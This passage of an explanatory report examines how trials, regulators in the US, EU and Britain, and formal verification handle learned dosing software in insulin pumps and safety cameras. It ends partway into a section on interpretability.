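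The trial also left a worrying result unexplained. The Control-IQ group had 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketones short of ketoacidosis, against 2 in the comparison group. Two thirds of participants used Control-IQ, so about 10 of the 15 episodes would be expected in that group if the true rates were equal. If the episodes were also independent, 13 or more would occur there about 8% of the time. But home meters recorded 14 raised ketone readings with Control-IQ and 15 in the comparison group, which was half the size. The FDA could not tell whether the device caused the difference in reported episodes or whether participants in one group were more likely to tell their clinic about them.

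Tandem responded to one safety problem with Control-IQ by changing the user guide and training instead of the software. The system's dose calculator fills in the current sensor reading but doesn't account for whether glucose is rising or falling. When wearers started above 250 mg/dL and accepted the calculated dose, 13% of doses led to at least five low readings within five hours, compared with 9% when they adjusted the entry or the dose.

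The FDA decided that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, but it ordered a study of at least 1,354 wearers for one year after sale. The original participants were unusually well educated, and there were too few of them to compare rates of severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

Later versions needed much smaller studies. In June 2020 the FDA extended Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13 and required the follow-up study to include them (Innolitics, 2020). For people who need a lot of insulin, Innolitics (2023) lists a 13-week study of 34 adults, which had no control group and compared results with past rates from a patient registry. The maker of Control-IQ+ again used registry rates as the comparison for severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis (Innolitics, 2025). The FDA cleared that version with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

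### The iLet trial

The iLet trial was larger but shorter, enrolling 440 people aged 6 or older at 16 clinics and lasting 13 weeks. About 330 used the iLet, and the others kept their usual treatment and wore a glucose sensor. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch congress report, 31% of participants already used a partly automated system when they joined. In that respect, the comparison was stricter than Control-IQ's, whose control group had no automated dosing.

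HbA1c ended about half a percentage point lower with the iLet than with usual care. A later review, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, found reductions of 0.5 to 0.6 points across four randomised studies. All four lasted 13 weeks. They may share some participants, so they probably add less independent evidence than four entirely separate studies would.

The evidence on severe lows is less reassuring. In the trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, there were 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care, or roughly ten events and three in the main comparison. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Two people using the iLet developed ketoacidosis. The FDA nevertheless found the device substantially equivalent to Control-IQ.

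### Dose limits and fallback modes

Both systems have fixed limits, which FDA compares:

| Limit | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 15 units an hour | 11.5 units an hour |
| Single dose | 25 units | 30 units, or 24 for an announced meal |
| Automatic correction | 6 units | 3 units, or 6 after a fingerstick reading |

These limits have to allow for people who need a lot of insulin, so they are loose for everyone else. An adult who needs 20 units of background insulin a day would receive a full day's worth in under two hours at the iLet's highest rate. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, an unnecessary correction of 3 units could take it from 150 to 30 mg/dL. A cap can prevent the largest errors, but unlike the scanner beside the robot arm, it isn't enough on its own to show that the device is safe.

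A cap also cannot detect a false reading. The drug hydroxyurea makes some sensors read too high, which could lead the iLet to give too much insulin. The safeguard is a warning not to use the system while taking hydroxyurea, as stated in the decision summary on Innolitics' *K220916 · Beta Bionics, Inc. · QJI · May 19, 2023 · Clinical Chemistry* (2023).

An automated insulin system needs a fallback for when sensor data stop arriving. After 20 minutes without data, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the background dose programmed in advance, according to Innolitics. The iLet estimates a background dose from the wearer's past needs and accepts fingerstick readings in place of sensor data. If the sensor stays offline for too long, the iLet shows a countdown and stops dosing. Its fallback is more tailored to the wearer, but if the software has adapted wrongly, the fallback dose may repeat the error.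 In a separate test, 54 people used the iLet's fallback for about 50 hours each, less than four months of use in total, and none had severe low blood sugar.

### A neural network in the loop

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at UVA took a cautious route to a learned controller by training a neural network to reproduce the doses of their existing model-predictive controller. This solves much of the specification problem, because the correct output for every input is the dose the original algorithm would give. Engineers can compare the two on millions of simulated cases. The network also needs much less computing power than the original, so it could run on a small pump.

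Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a trial registry entry, describes a randomised crossover trial with 15 participants. Each used one controller for 18 hours and then switched to the other. Glucose stayed in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller, and no serious adverse events occurred. UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the network as safe. But the 15 participants used the network for only 270 hours in total, which can show that it works but provides almost no evidence about rare overdoses.

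The next trial was longer but had even fewer participants. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports on six adults who spent a week on their usual treatment and a week on a system with a much smaller network. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

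That is close agreement, since 0.0317 units is a tiny dose. But if the network issues a command every five minutes, 1% is about three commands a day, and the figure does not show how far off those were. For safety, the largest possible difference matters more than the typical one. Even a network that matched the original algorithm perfectly would copy any mistakes in it.

### What a few hundred people can show

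Trials are good at finding common problems, such as the software faults in the Control-IQ trial. A trial in which 112 people use a device has a 95% chance of including at least one person who experiences a fault that affects 2.6% of wearers during the trial.

The evidence on rare failures is weaker. The Control-IQ group had no severe lows in 56 person-years. By the same zero-failure calculation as for the robot's camera, this supports a rate of at most 5.4 per 100 person-years, with 95% confidence. For comparison, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* reports 51 severe lows in about 273 person-years among users of Loop, which is open-source insulin software. Five involved a seizure or loss of consciousness, a rate of 1.8 per 100 person-years. A device with that rate would have about a 36% chance of getting through 56 person-years without such an event.

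The Loop researchers attributed only one of the 51 severe lows to the software. At that rate, a trial the size of Control-IQ's would have about an 81% chance of including no software-related severe lows. People with type 1 diabetes also have severe lows for many other reasons, so investigators may not recognise one that the software caused.

The larger post-sale study helps, but it could also miss a rare fatal fault. If a fault killed one wearer per 10,000 years of use, a one-year study of 1,354 people would have about a 13% chance of including at least one such death. Among 100,000 wearers, the same fault would kill about ten people each year.

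Some failures also arise in software that the trial never tested. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the batteries of pumps running Control-IQ until the pumps shut down. The FDA's notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. In late 2023 Insulet corrected an Omnipod 5 app for Android phones that could miss a decimal point typed at the start of a dose, so that ".5" became 5 units. Neither fault was in the automatic dosing algorithm, so a longer trial of it would not have found them.

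## How do European and British medical device rules treat learned software?

To sell an insulin pump in the European Union, a company must have a notified body assess it under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, even if the FDA has already authorised it. The Regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, because the device's own measurements largely determine the treatment. American law puts automated insulin controllers in class II. The European class has stricter requirements for clinical evidence, but sets no fixed limit on how often the software may be wrong.

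### What the Regulation requires of software

Under section 17 of Annex I, manufacturers must design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. They must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible, and follow the state of the art in development, risk management, information security, verification and validation.

A frozen dosing network is repeatable because the same inputs produce the same dose. Reliability is harder to show, since two nearly identical glucose records could lead to very different doses. If the network keeps learning, the pump may respond differently to the same readings in March and June, so the manufacturer has to explain in what sense it is repeatable.

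The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which for class III generally requires a clinical investigation, the Regulation's term for a trial. A company that modifies its own marketed device does not need a new investigation if it shows that the new version is equivalent to the old one and the notified body agrees that the existing clinical data are sufficient. The criteria for equivalence include similar software algorithms. A retrained network with the same architecture looks similar, but it might choose different doses in situations that never arose in the original trial.

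Article 61(10) lets some manufacturers rely on non-clinical tests alone if they can justify why clinical data are not appropriate. The rule for class III devices still applies, so simulations and bench tests cannot normally replace a trial of the pump.

Clinical evaluation continues after the sale. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* explains that the manufacturer must have sufficient evidence that the product achieves its purpose for as long as it is on the market. For a class III device, the manufacturer updates a safety report every year and the notified body evaluates it. The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. For the pump, this could reveal a gradual increase in mild lows before anyone is seriously harmed.

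The notified body must approve any change to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. Retraining a dosing network is meant to change its performance, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that retraining needs no approval. The Regulation has no counterpart to the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### What notified bodies ask about AI

The German notified bodies' alliance (IG-NB) and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, set out their expectations in a joint questionnaire, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). They adopted version 1 on 14 November 2024 to replace an earlier questionnaire by IG-NB alone. Version 1.1 followed on 10 December 2024 and was still active on 30 June 2026, according to Team-NB (2026). Manufacturers do not have to use the questionnaire, but they can use it to see what an assessor is likely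 to ask.

In version 1, the notified bodies state that they do not currently consider devices that learn in use "certifiable", unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of its documented validation. Their reason is practical: manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for such devices. Learning generally changes a device's performance, and a change beyond a certain threshold, which the questionnaire does not specify, may require a new conformity assessment.

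This position leaves room for some learning. A pump maker could validate a range of dosing behaviour and use conventional code to keep the adapting network within that range. One question covers operational limits, with dose limits as the example, and how they are enforced. It is less clear whether a manufacturer could validate the learning procedure itself across many wearers, which is roughly how the FDA cleared the adaptive iLet.

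Most of the questionnaire is about processes, such as who labelled the data, whether the manufacturer can reproduce its test results, and how it keeps test data out of training. But several questions would be difficult for the maker of a dosing network to answer. One is whether the clinical benefit of using AI outweighs the added risk, compared with conventional methods. In its trial, the University of Virginia's neural network controlled glucose no better than the conventional controller it copied, so its maker would have to point to some other advantage, such as a smaller pump.

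Another question concerns predictions that change their own outcomes. Suppose the network predicts low blood sugar and the pump prevents it by withholding insulin. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the log. If the manufacturer retrains the network on such logs without correcting for the pump's intervention, the network could learn to treat a dangerous pattern as harmless. The notified bodies suggest diagramming cause and effect, watching for shifts in the data and, if necessary, observing an unaffected control group.

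### What they ask about explaining a model

The notified bodies ask how far a model's results rest on causal relationships, and why the manufacturer did not choose a simpler, more interpretable model. For data in tables, they also ask whether the manufacturer has considered:

- showing which inputs most influenced an individual result;
- calculating how much an input would have to change to alter the result;
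- plotting how the output depends on each input.

Another question is whether the manufacturer has considered synthesising inputs that activate the model very strongly. This technique comes closer to studying a network's internal workings than anything in the FDA guidance on change plans.

These questions have little legal weight. Most entries in the questionnaire cite a law or a standard, but the reference field is blank for the three questions on tabular data, the one on synthesised inputs and the one on simpler models. The question about causal relationships does cite general standards for quality management and software. A manufacturer that considered an explanation method and rejected it can therefore answer truthfully without producing an explanation. The notified bodies do not require any test of whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

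### How the AI Act applies to devices

The questionnaire leaves out the specific requirements of the AI Act, which the notified bodies plan to cover in a later revision. Because a notified body must assess the pump, its learned dosing software will count as high-risk under that act. Unlike machinery, medical devices remain directly subject to the high-risk requirements, which apply to them from 2 August 2028.

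A pump maker will not need a separate AI assessment. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the notified body checks that the AI requirements are met during the device assessment. It also assesses the quality management system that the Act requires.

The Commission must also adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where device law or another product law already protects people at least as well. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. Their aim, according to a recital, is to reduce duplication and paperwork. The comparison could be hard for data quality, because device law requires evidence that the pump works for its intended patients, while the AI Act has detailed rules on the data used to train its software. The Commission will have to decide whether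 the two are equivalent.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, has published guidance on applying the two laws together. The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, offers a "first set of answers" to manufacturers' questions. MDCG (2025) stresses that these answers are not legally binding, and they predate the July 2026 amendments.

The AI Act and medical device law are poorly aligned on planned changes. From 2028, a retraining that the manufacturer determined in advance could need no new assessment under the AI Act but still have to wait for the notified body's approval under device law.

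In *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, the German electrical engineering association VDE proposes closing this gap with an "anticipatory" assessment, in which the notified body would assess a PCCP together with the original device. VDE also notes that medical AI on the European and American markets has generally been static, so notified bodies would have few precedents.

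### The proposed revision of the device rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the Medical Device Regulation. It would move AI requirements for devices from the AI Act into device law, much as the EU has since done for machinery. Article 5(8) of the proposal would let the Commission amend the safety and performance requirements through delegated acts. The German Medical Association (2026) doubts that this would protect patients equally well, because the AI Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to ensure human oversight, control input data and report incidents. Requirements for a device's design would not replace these duties. The objection matters most for hospital equipment, since a person wearing a pump at home has no organisation overseeing each dose.

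The proposal would also end the five-year limit on certificates, according to Taylor (2026), in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk, and Team-NB has suggested changes to that plan. Reviews of learned software could then follow the pace of updates, unlike a fixed expiry date. But there would no longer be a deadline that forces a full review of a device even when nobody has reported a problem.

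The proposal was still under debate in July 2026. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a revision, a pump maker cannot rely on the proposal to release a retrained network.

### Britain's AI Airlock

Northern Ireland applies the EU's device regulations. Great Britain still uses rules based on the older EU directives, and its approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using its AI Airlock programme to test how well these rules suit AI. Companies bring real products, and the MHRA works through the difficult questions with them before writing guidance.

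The pilot began in April 2024 with four companies. According to MHRA, it identified possible improvements in validating synthetic data, explaining AI decisions and dealing with invented outputs. A second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, selected seven products from 51 applications. The seven included software for writing up consultations, detecting genetic eye disease and examining tissue samples. None of them sets a dose automatically, and four of the seven took part only through simulated exercises, so the results are only indirectly relevant to an insulin pump.

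The clearest result about evidence comes from tests of TORTUS, which uses a language model to write clinical notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes testing two of its safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then alongside real consultations. The first safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The second, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the model. With the safeguards active, the share of notes from real consultations with possible out-of-scope content fell from about 39% to 20%. The first safeguard presumably accounts for most of that drop, though MHRA does not separate their effects.

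A pump maker could make the same mistake by testing mainly against simulated extreme sensor errors, when wearers more often forget to enter a snack. Those errors would still be worth testing because a rare one can kill, but passing the tests would not show how the pump performs in ordinary use.

The trials also give reason to doubt that human checking will remain an effective safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989, or roughly one error in 90 items, and workshop participants expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust it. MHRA recommends that manufacturers monitor whether oversight remains effective. How long users spend reviewing and how much they edit could serve as indirect signs.

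The MHRA wants manufacturers to justify performance thresholds clinically as well as statistically. With enough users, a comparison can detect differences too small to matter clinically. For example, if time in range varies between wearers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison of two groups of 50,000 can detect a difference of 0.2 points, or about three minutes a day. For a rare disease, there may be too few patients to detect an important decline.

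### What the Airlock found about explanations

In the Airlock's second phase, the MHRA distinguished explanations by audience. Regulators may need to know which features a model uses in general, what its limits are and how the manufacturer controls it. Clinicians may need to know why the model produced a particular result and when to override it. Patients may need to know that a device uses AI, what the AI does and what safeguards exist.

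PANProfiler's developers tried to make explanations measurable by linking the software's analysis of bowel cancer tissue images to the composition of the tissue and the tumour. An auditor can verify this more easily than a coloured map of the regions that influenced a result. The link is useful evidence that an output makes biological sense, but it does not establish that the network used those features to produce the output, and MHRA does not propose a test for whether it did.

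MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* says that participants in the pilot's explainability workshop treated explanations as critical for trust and for reducing harm to patients. Those two aims can conflict, because a plausible but wrong explanation could increase a doctor's trust in a bad dose.

### Change plans in Britain

British law already requires reassessment of significant changes, but the MHRA found the guidance dated and hard to apply to AI. The type of technical change alone does not determine whether a change is significant. Under a plan explored for DeepX, which assesses skin lesions, clinicians would confirm its results less often. This could change the risk considerably even though the model would stay the same. An update to PANProfiler improved performance without altering its intended purpose or risk class. Its makers concluded that current rules could treat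 the update as non-significant, but that clearer guidance was necessary.

The most detailed plan came from Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that drafts discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. The team can release a planned change only if the new version meets thresholds on the same measures it tracks in daily use, such as the rate of invented content. The project also confirmed that using a language model as a judge is not sufficient as the only check.

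Britain had no legal provision for such plans during these trials. On 8 May 2026, MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which would create one. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, a manufacturer could make changes within a plan without full re-certification if an approved body had approved the plan and the technical documentation included it. The scheme would exclude the lowest-risk devices and general laboratory tests, which need no approved body.

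Latham & Watkins say the provision is for "software as a medical device", which usually means software that is a device in its own right. A dosing app that controls a separate pump would fit that description. Code built into the pump might not, so the pump's maker would need to confirm that the provision covers it before relying on a plan.

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended staged rollouts, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). A staged rollout would suit a retrained dosing network. Suppose a new version seriously harms one wearer in 1,000 during its first month. A first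 stage with 3,000 wearers would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. It would harm about three people, compared with about 100 if the version went to 100,000 wearers immediately.

### Principles shared across borders

In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change plans. A plan should cover only specific changes within the device's original intended use, and risk should guide it from start to finish. Manufacturers should support the plan with evidence gathered before and after each change, be open with users about it, and manage it throughout the product's life. The principles are not binding, and a plan authorised by one regulator has no legal effect in another country.

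The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has consulted on what change plans should contain. Its separate draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), extends the forum's principles of good machine learning practice to deployment, monitoring and withdrawal from use.

### May a manufacturer retrain a dosing algorithm without new review?

A manufacturer may retrain a network in its own laboratory whenever it likes. The law controls the release of the new version to wearers, and the answer depends on the market:

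| Market | Manufacturer releases a retrained version | Pump keeps learning from its wearer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No new review if the change is within an authorised PCCP and the manufacturer follows the plan | Possible if the FDA has authorised the method of adaptation with the device |
| European Union | Notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance | Not certifiable unless safeguards keep it within the validated scope |
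| Great Britain | Approved body reviews significant changes; the May 2026 draft would exempt those within an approved plan | No specific rule, so approved bodies judge each case |

The American approach is the most permissive, but a pump maker would still have to persuade the FDA that its tests could catch a dangerous version of the software even if no reviewer saw the results.

A company that sells in all three markets could have American wearers on its fifth version while Europeans still use the second. Europeans would wait months for any improvements, but the delay would also protect them from any hidden faults, which may show up first in the American data. Evidence from use would also be split between the versions.

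## Can a mathematical proof about a network count as evidence?

A proof about a dosing network covers even glucose histories that nobody thought to test. Formal verification tools for neural networks prove that for every input in a specified region, the output stays within a specified range. For an insulin pump, the statement might be "whenever glucose is below 80 mg/dL, the dose is zero, whatever the other inputs". The tool either returns a proof, returns a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or runs out of time without an answer.

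### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. These are neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative value into zero. Suppose a tiny network with two ReLUs calculates a correction dose y, in units of insulin:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Here x is how far glucose is above its target, in steps of 50 mg/dL, and ranges from 0 to 3. The maker wants to prove that the dose never exceeds 1 unit.

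The quickest method is to calculate each neuron's range separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3, and the second's between 0 and 2. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the dose between −2 and 3 units, so the proof fails. The bound is correct but loose, because a dose of 3 would require x = 3 in the first neuron and x ≤ 1 in the second, and both neurons have the same input.

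Splitting the problem into cases solves this. When x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the dose is x. When x is above 1, both neurons are on and the dose is x − (x − 1), which is 1. This proves that the dose always lies between 0 and 1.

Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools tighten the bounds first and split into cases only where necessary.

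### From hours to seconds

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of mathematical proof on networks built for a real task. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

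Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied, taking an average of about 11 minutes per network. Another property set a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it took an average of 2.7 hours for each of 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four more.

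The current tools are much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed about two seconds for a proof on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. These are some of its results:

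| Network | Parameters | Question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right throughout a region? | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Can small pixel changes alter the label? | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers chosen for difficulty | Not given | The same | 38 of 60 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the scope of the claim and the network's arithmetic, as well as the network's size. A tool can easily prove something about one pixel of one picture in a huge network, yet fail on a small transformer, whose arithmetic is more complicated.

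Speed matters most when a manufacturer retrains the network, because neither the old proof nor the old test hours apply to the new version. At two seconds per proof, a computer could repeat 186 proofs in about six minutes. A pump maker's change plan could therefore require, as an acceptance criterion, a proof that each new version stays within the dose limits.

### Proofs about the whole loop

A proof that the wearer is safe has to cover the controller and the body together. A limit on a single dose is not enough, because several permitted doses can add up to a harmful total.

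One approach is to calculate reachable sets. The engineer starts with a range of possible states, such as glucose from 100 to 140 mg/dL, and calculates every dose the network might give and every glucose value that might follow. The resulting glucose range is the starting point for the next step. If the bounds are loose, the error compounds. If each five-minute step makes the range 5% too wide, a range that starts 40 mg/dL wide grows to about 230 mg/dL after three hours, which is too wide to prove anything useful.

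A barrier certificate avoids the long calculation. It is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and nonnegative in every permitted starting state. If no step of the controller can take h from nonnegative to negative, the system never becomes unsafe, however long it runs.

In a deliberately simple model of an insulin pump, one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and nothing else changes it. With glucose g and I units of injected insulin that have not yet acted, take

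h = g − 70 − 40 × I.

At 150 mg/dL with 1.5 units still to act, h is 20, so the pump may give at most another half unit. As the insulin acts, g falls by exactly as much as the last term shrinks, so h stays constant between doses. If every dose leaves h at zero or above, glucose never falls below 70. The remaining task is to prove that the network never gives more than h allows for any g and I in the range, which is the kind of question verification tools can answer.

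A Lyapunov function is used similarly to prove that a system settles at its target. The function is zero there, positive elsewhere, and must decrease at every step.

One set of competition questions concerned the stability of a small quadrotor drone under a neural controller, with six state variables and 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 questions within a limit of roughly half a minute per question, and no other tool settled more than nine. Another set combined controllers, system dynamics and neural safety certificates, with two to six state variables and up to about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 questions, finding that six of the certificates held and six did not.

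Three recent papers extend these methods. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies fast bounding methods to barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that act on an inexact estimate of the state, as a pump with an imperfect sensor normally does. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates and conventional proof software checks them.

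### Where a proof fits into the rules

IEC 61508-3 already includes formal methods among its techniques. In August 2024 IEC added TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software. Its central concept is the "assurance point", which consists of two items, such as a requirements document and a program, and a property of both that somebody could formally prove. A file containing a network, a document that sets a dose limit, and the property that the network never exceeds that limit seem to fit this definition.

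The specification is written for developers who work from a formal statement of the safety requirements. The maker of a pump could write one for a dose limit, but the maker of the person-detecting camera could not write one for "person". Success at an assurance point only increases confidence that the software meets its SIL requirements, so a proof would strengthen a claim of SIL 2 without establishing it. According to a note in the specification, a proof may also be too complex for an assessor to check completely.

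According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508-3, which is still unpublished, clarifies the requirements on formal methods in every phase of software development and refers to TS 61508-3-2. For a class II network, the manufacturer would still have to meet the separate AI requirements.

TR 5469 is more pessimistic about formal verification. The annex, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, rates it as possible to some degree but "hardly possible for the whole AI system", partly because of the amount of executable code. That is fair for a camera with its drivers and graphics libraries, but too pessimistic for the trained part of a small dosing controller, since tools now routinely prove or disprove properties of networks with thousands of parameters.

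Neural networks also have their own standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, which typically concern whether small changes to an input can change the output. The standard gives manufacturers and assessors a shared method, but a robust network can still be wrong, for example by consistently labeling a crouching worker in camera images as a box.

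The rules described so far don't exclude a proof. A European notified body has to judge a manufacturer's own solution where no standard exists, and the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices accepts mathematical analysis if the manufacturer explains its assumptions. In aviation, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts to the competition, because it expects certification authorities to require high-assurance methods for such products. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about them. Both this and the work on ACAS Xu were research exercises, so neither shows that an authority would accept the result.

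### Which properties can anyone write down?

Even in ACAS Xu, with only five inputs, choosing the right property was difficult. One of the ten properties was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The tool found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The property was therefore too strict. A property that is too weak would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed and the mistake could go unnoticed.

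A proof adds least for the simplest properties. If the only requirement is that a dose stays below 1 unit, a line of conventional code can enforce it whatever the network does. A proof is more useful for rules that relate outputs to inputs, such as "a higher glucose reading never leads to a lower dose, all else being equal". The 2026 competition included 50 questions of this type about ACAS Xu, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. ACAS Xu may have good reasons to break such a rule, but a pump maker would want to know about each exception.

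For the camera, researchers usually prove a substitute for "the network detects every person", such as that the label stays the same under small changes to a picture. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of 100 cases of camera movement. The movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a worker who bends down changes the picture far more.

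Proofs that cover even small changes are hard to obtain for every picture. One of the competition's image classifiers, which its developer had trained to be easier to verify, labelled 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The verifier could guarantee a correct label for only 66% when each pixel might change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

Another approach replaces the real camera with a second network that generates pictures. In one set of competition questions, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is then easy to write: the estimate must be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 such questions, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. A robot maker could build a similar generator for people in different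 postures, but the proof would cover only the people it can draw, which might not include a worker crouching behind a trolley.

### What else can make a proof misleading?

The insulin certificate above is a valid proof about its model, but the model may not match the wearer. Suppose the wearer exercises and each unit lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 40. With glucose at 150 and 2 units still to act, the model predicts a low of 70, but the real value would be 30, a medical emergency. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, glucose would end at 50 even without exercise. Engineers can prove the property for a range of sensitivities and sensor errors, but the permitted doses shrink as the range widens. Choosing the range requires clinical data, so the proof does not replace the trial.

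The same problem affects the quadrotor. To keep the mathematics simple, the researchers replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. For that network, the two leading tools proved the stability condition for 68 of the 80 questions and found counterexamples for the other 12. How well the 68 proofs apply to a real drone depends on the size of the approximation error.

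Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. The problem persists in 2026. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software calculates it. A pump maker can leave a margin, for instance by proving a limit of 0.95 units when 1 unit is safe. The maker should also verify the version of the network that runs on the pump, because compressing a network to fit a small chip changes its parameters.

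The verifier itself may contain errors. In the main track of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs may have been correct, but a false one would have been hard to detect because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those questions, had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples.

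An assessor could ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers. It would be better if each verifier produced a complete proof that a small, separate program could check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

### Cheap proofs of conventional code

Conventional software already has such checkers. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would make formal verification much cheaper, because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what wrote it. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs, in a project with its partner Theorem. For comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

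Safety monitors could benefit greatly if proofs took less work to produce. The code that caps an insulin dose or cuts power to a robot arm is short, and engineers can state exactly what it should do. A manufacturer could prove that the cap applies to every dose request, including one interrupted by a lost connection. Proofs could also cover the ordinary software around the network. An attempt to prove that the Omnipod 5 app always requested the dose typed would have failed and exposed the fault that turned ".5" into 5 units.

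The proof would still depend on the limit being right, the sensor working and the hardware running the code correctly. It would also need to address the relevant hazard. For example, a proof that the pump's code can never crash from a memory error would be useful, but it would not show that a dose is appropriate.

Cheaper proofs of code make much less difference for trained weights. A manufacturer could prove that the software loads the right file and performs every multiplication correctly. But if the weights cause the camera system to miss a crouching worker, the verified software will still make that mistake.

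## What can mechanistic interpretability show about a controller?

A test can reveal that the camera misses a crouching worker, but not which features the network uses to detect people. Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to try to find this out from the network's internal computations. They record its activations, the values its neurons produce for a given input, then change some of them and see how the output changes. With these methods they have worked out much of how one game-playing network plans its moves, and have changed how robot arms behave without retraining their controllers.

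### Finding a feature and changing it

Suppose the stop decision depends on two quantities inside the camera's network: b, how strongly the picture contains a body shape, and v, how much vest-coloured fabric it contains. The camera sends the stop command when

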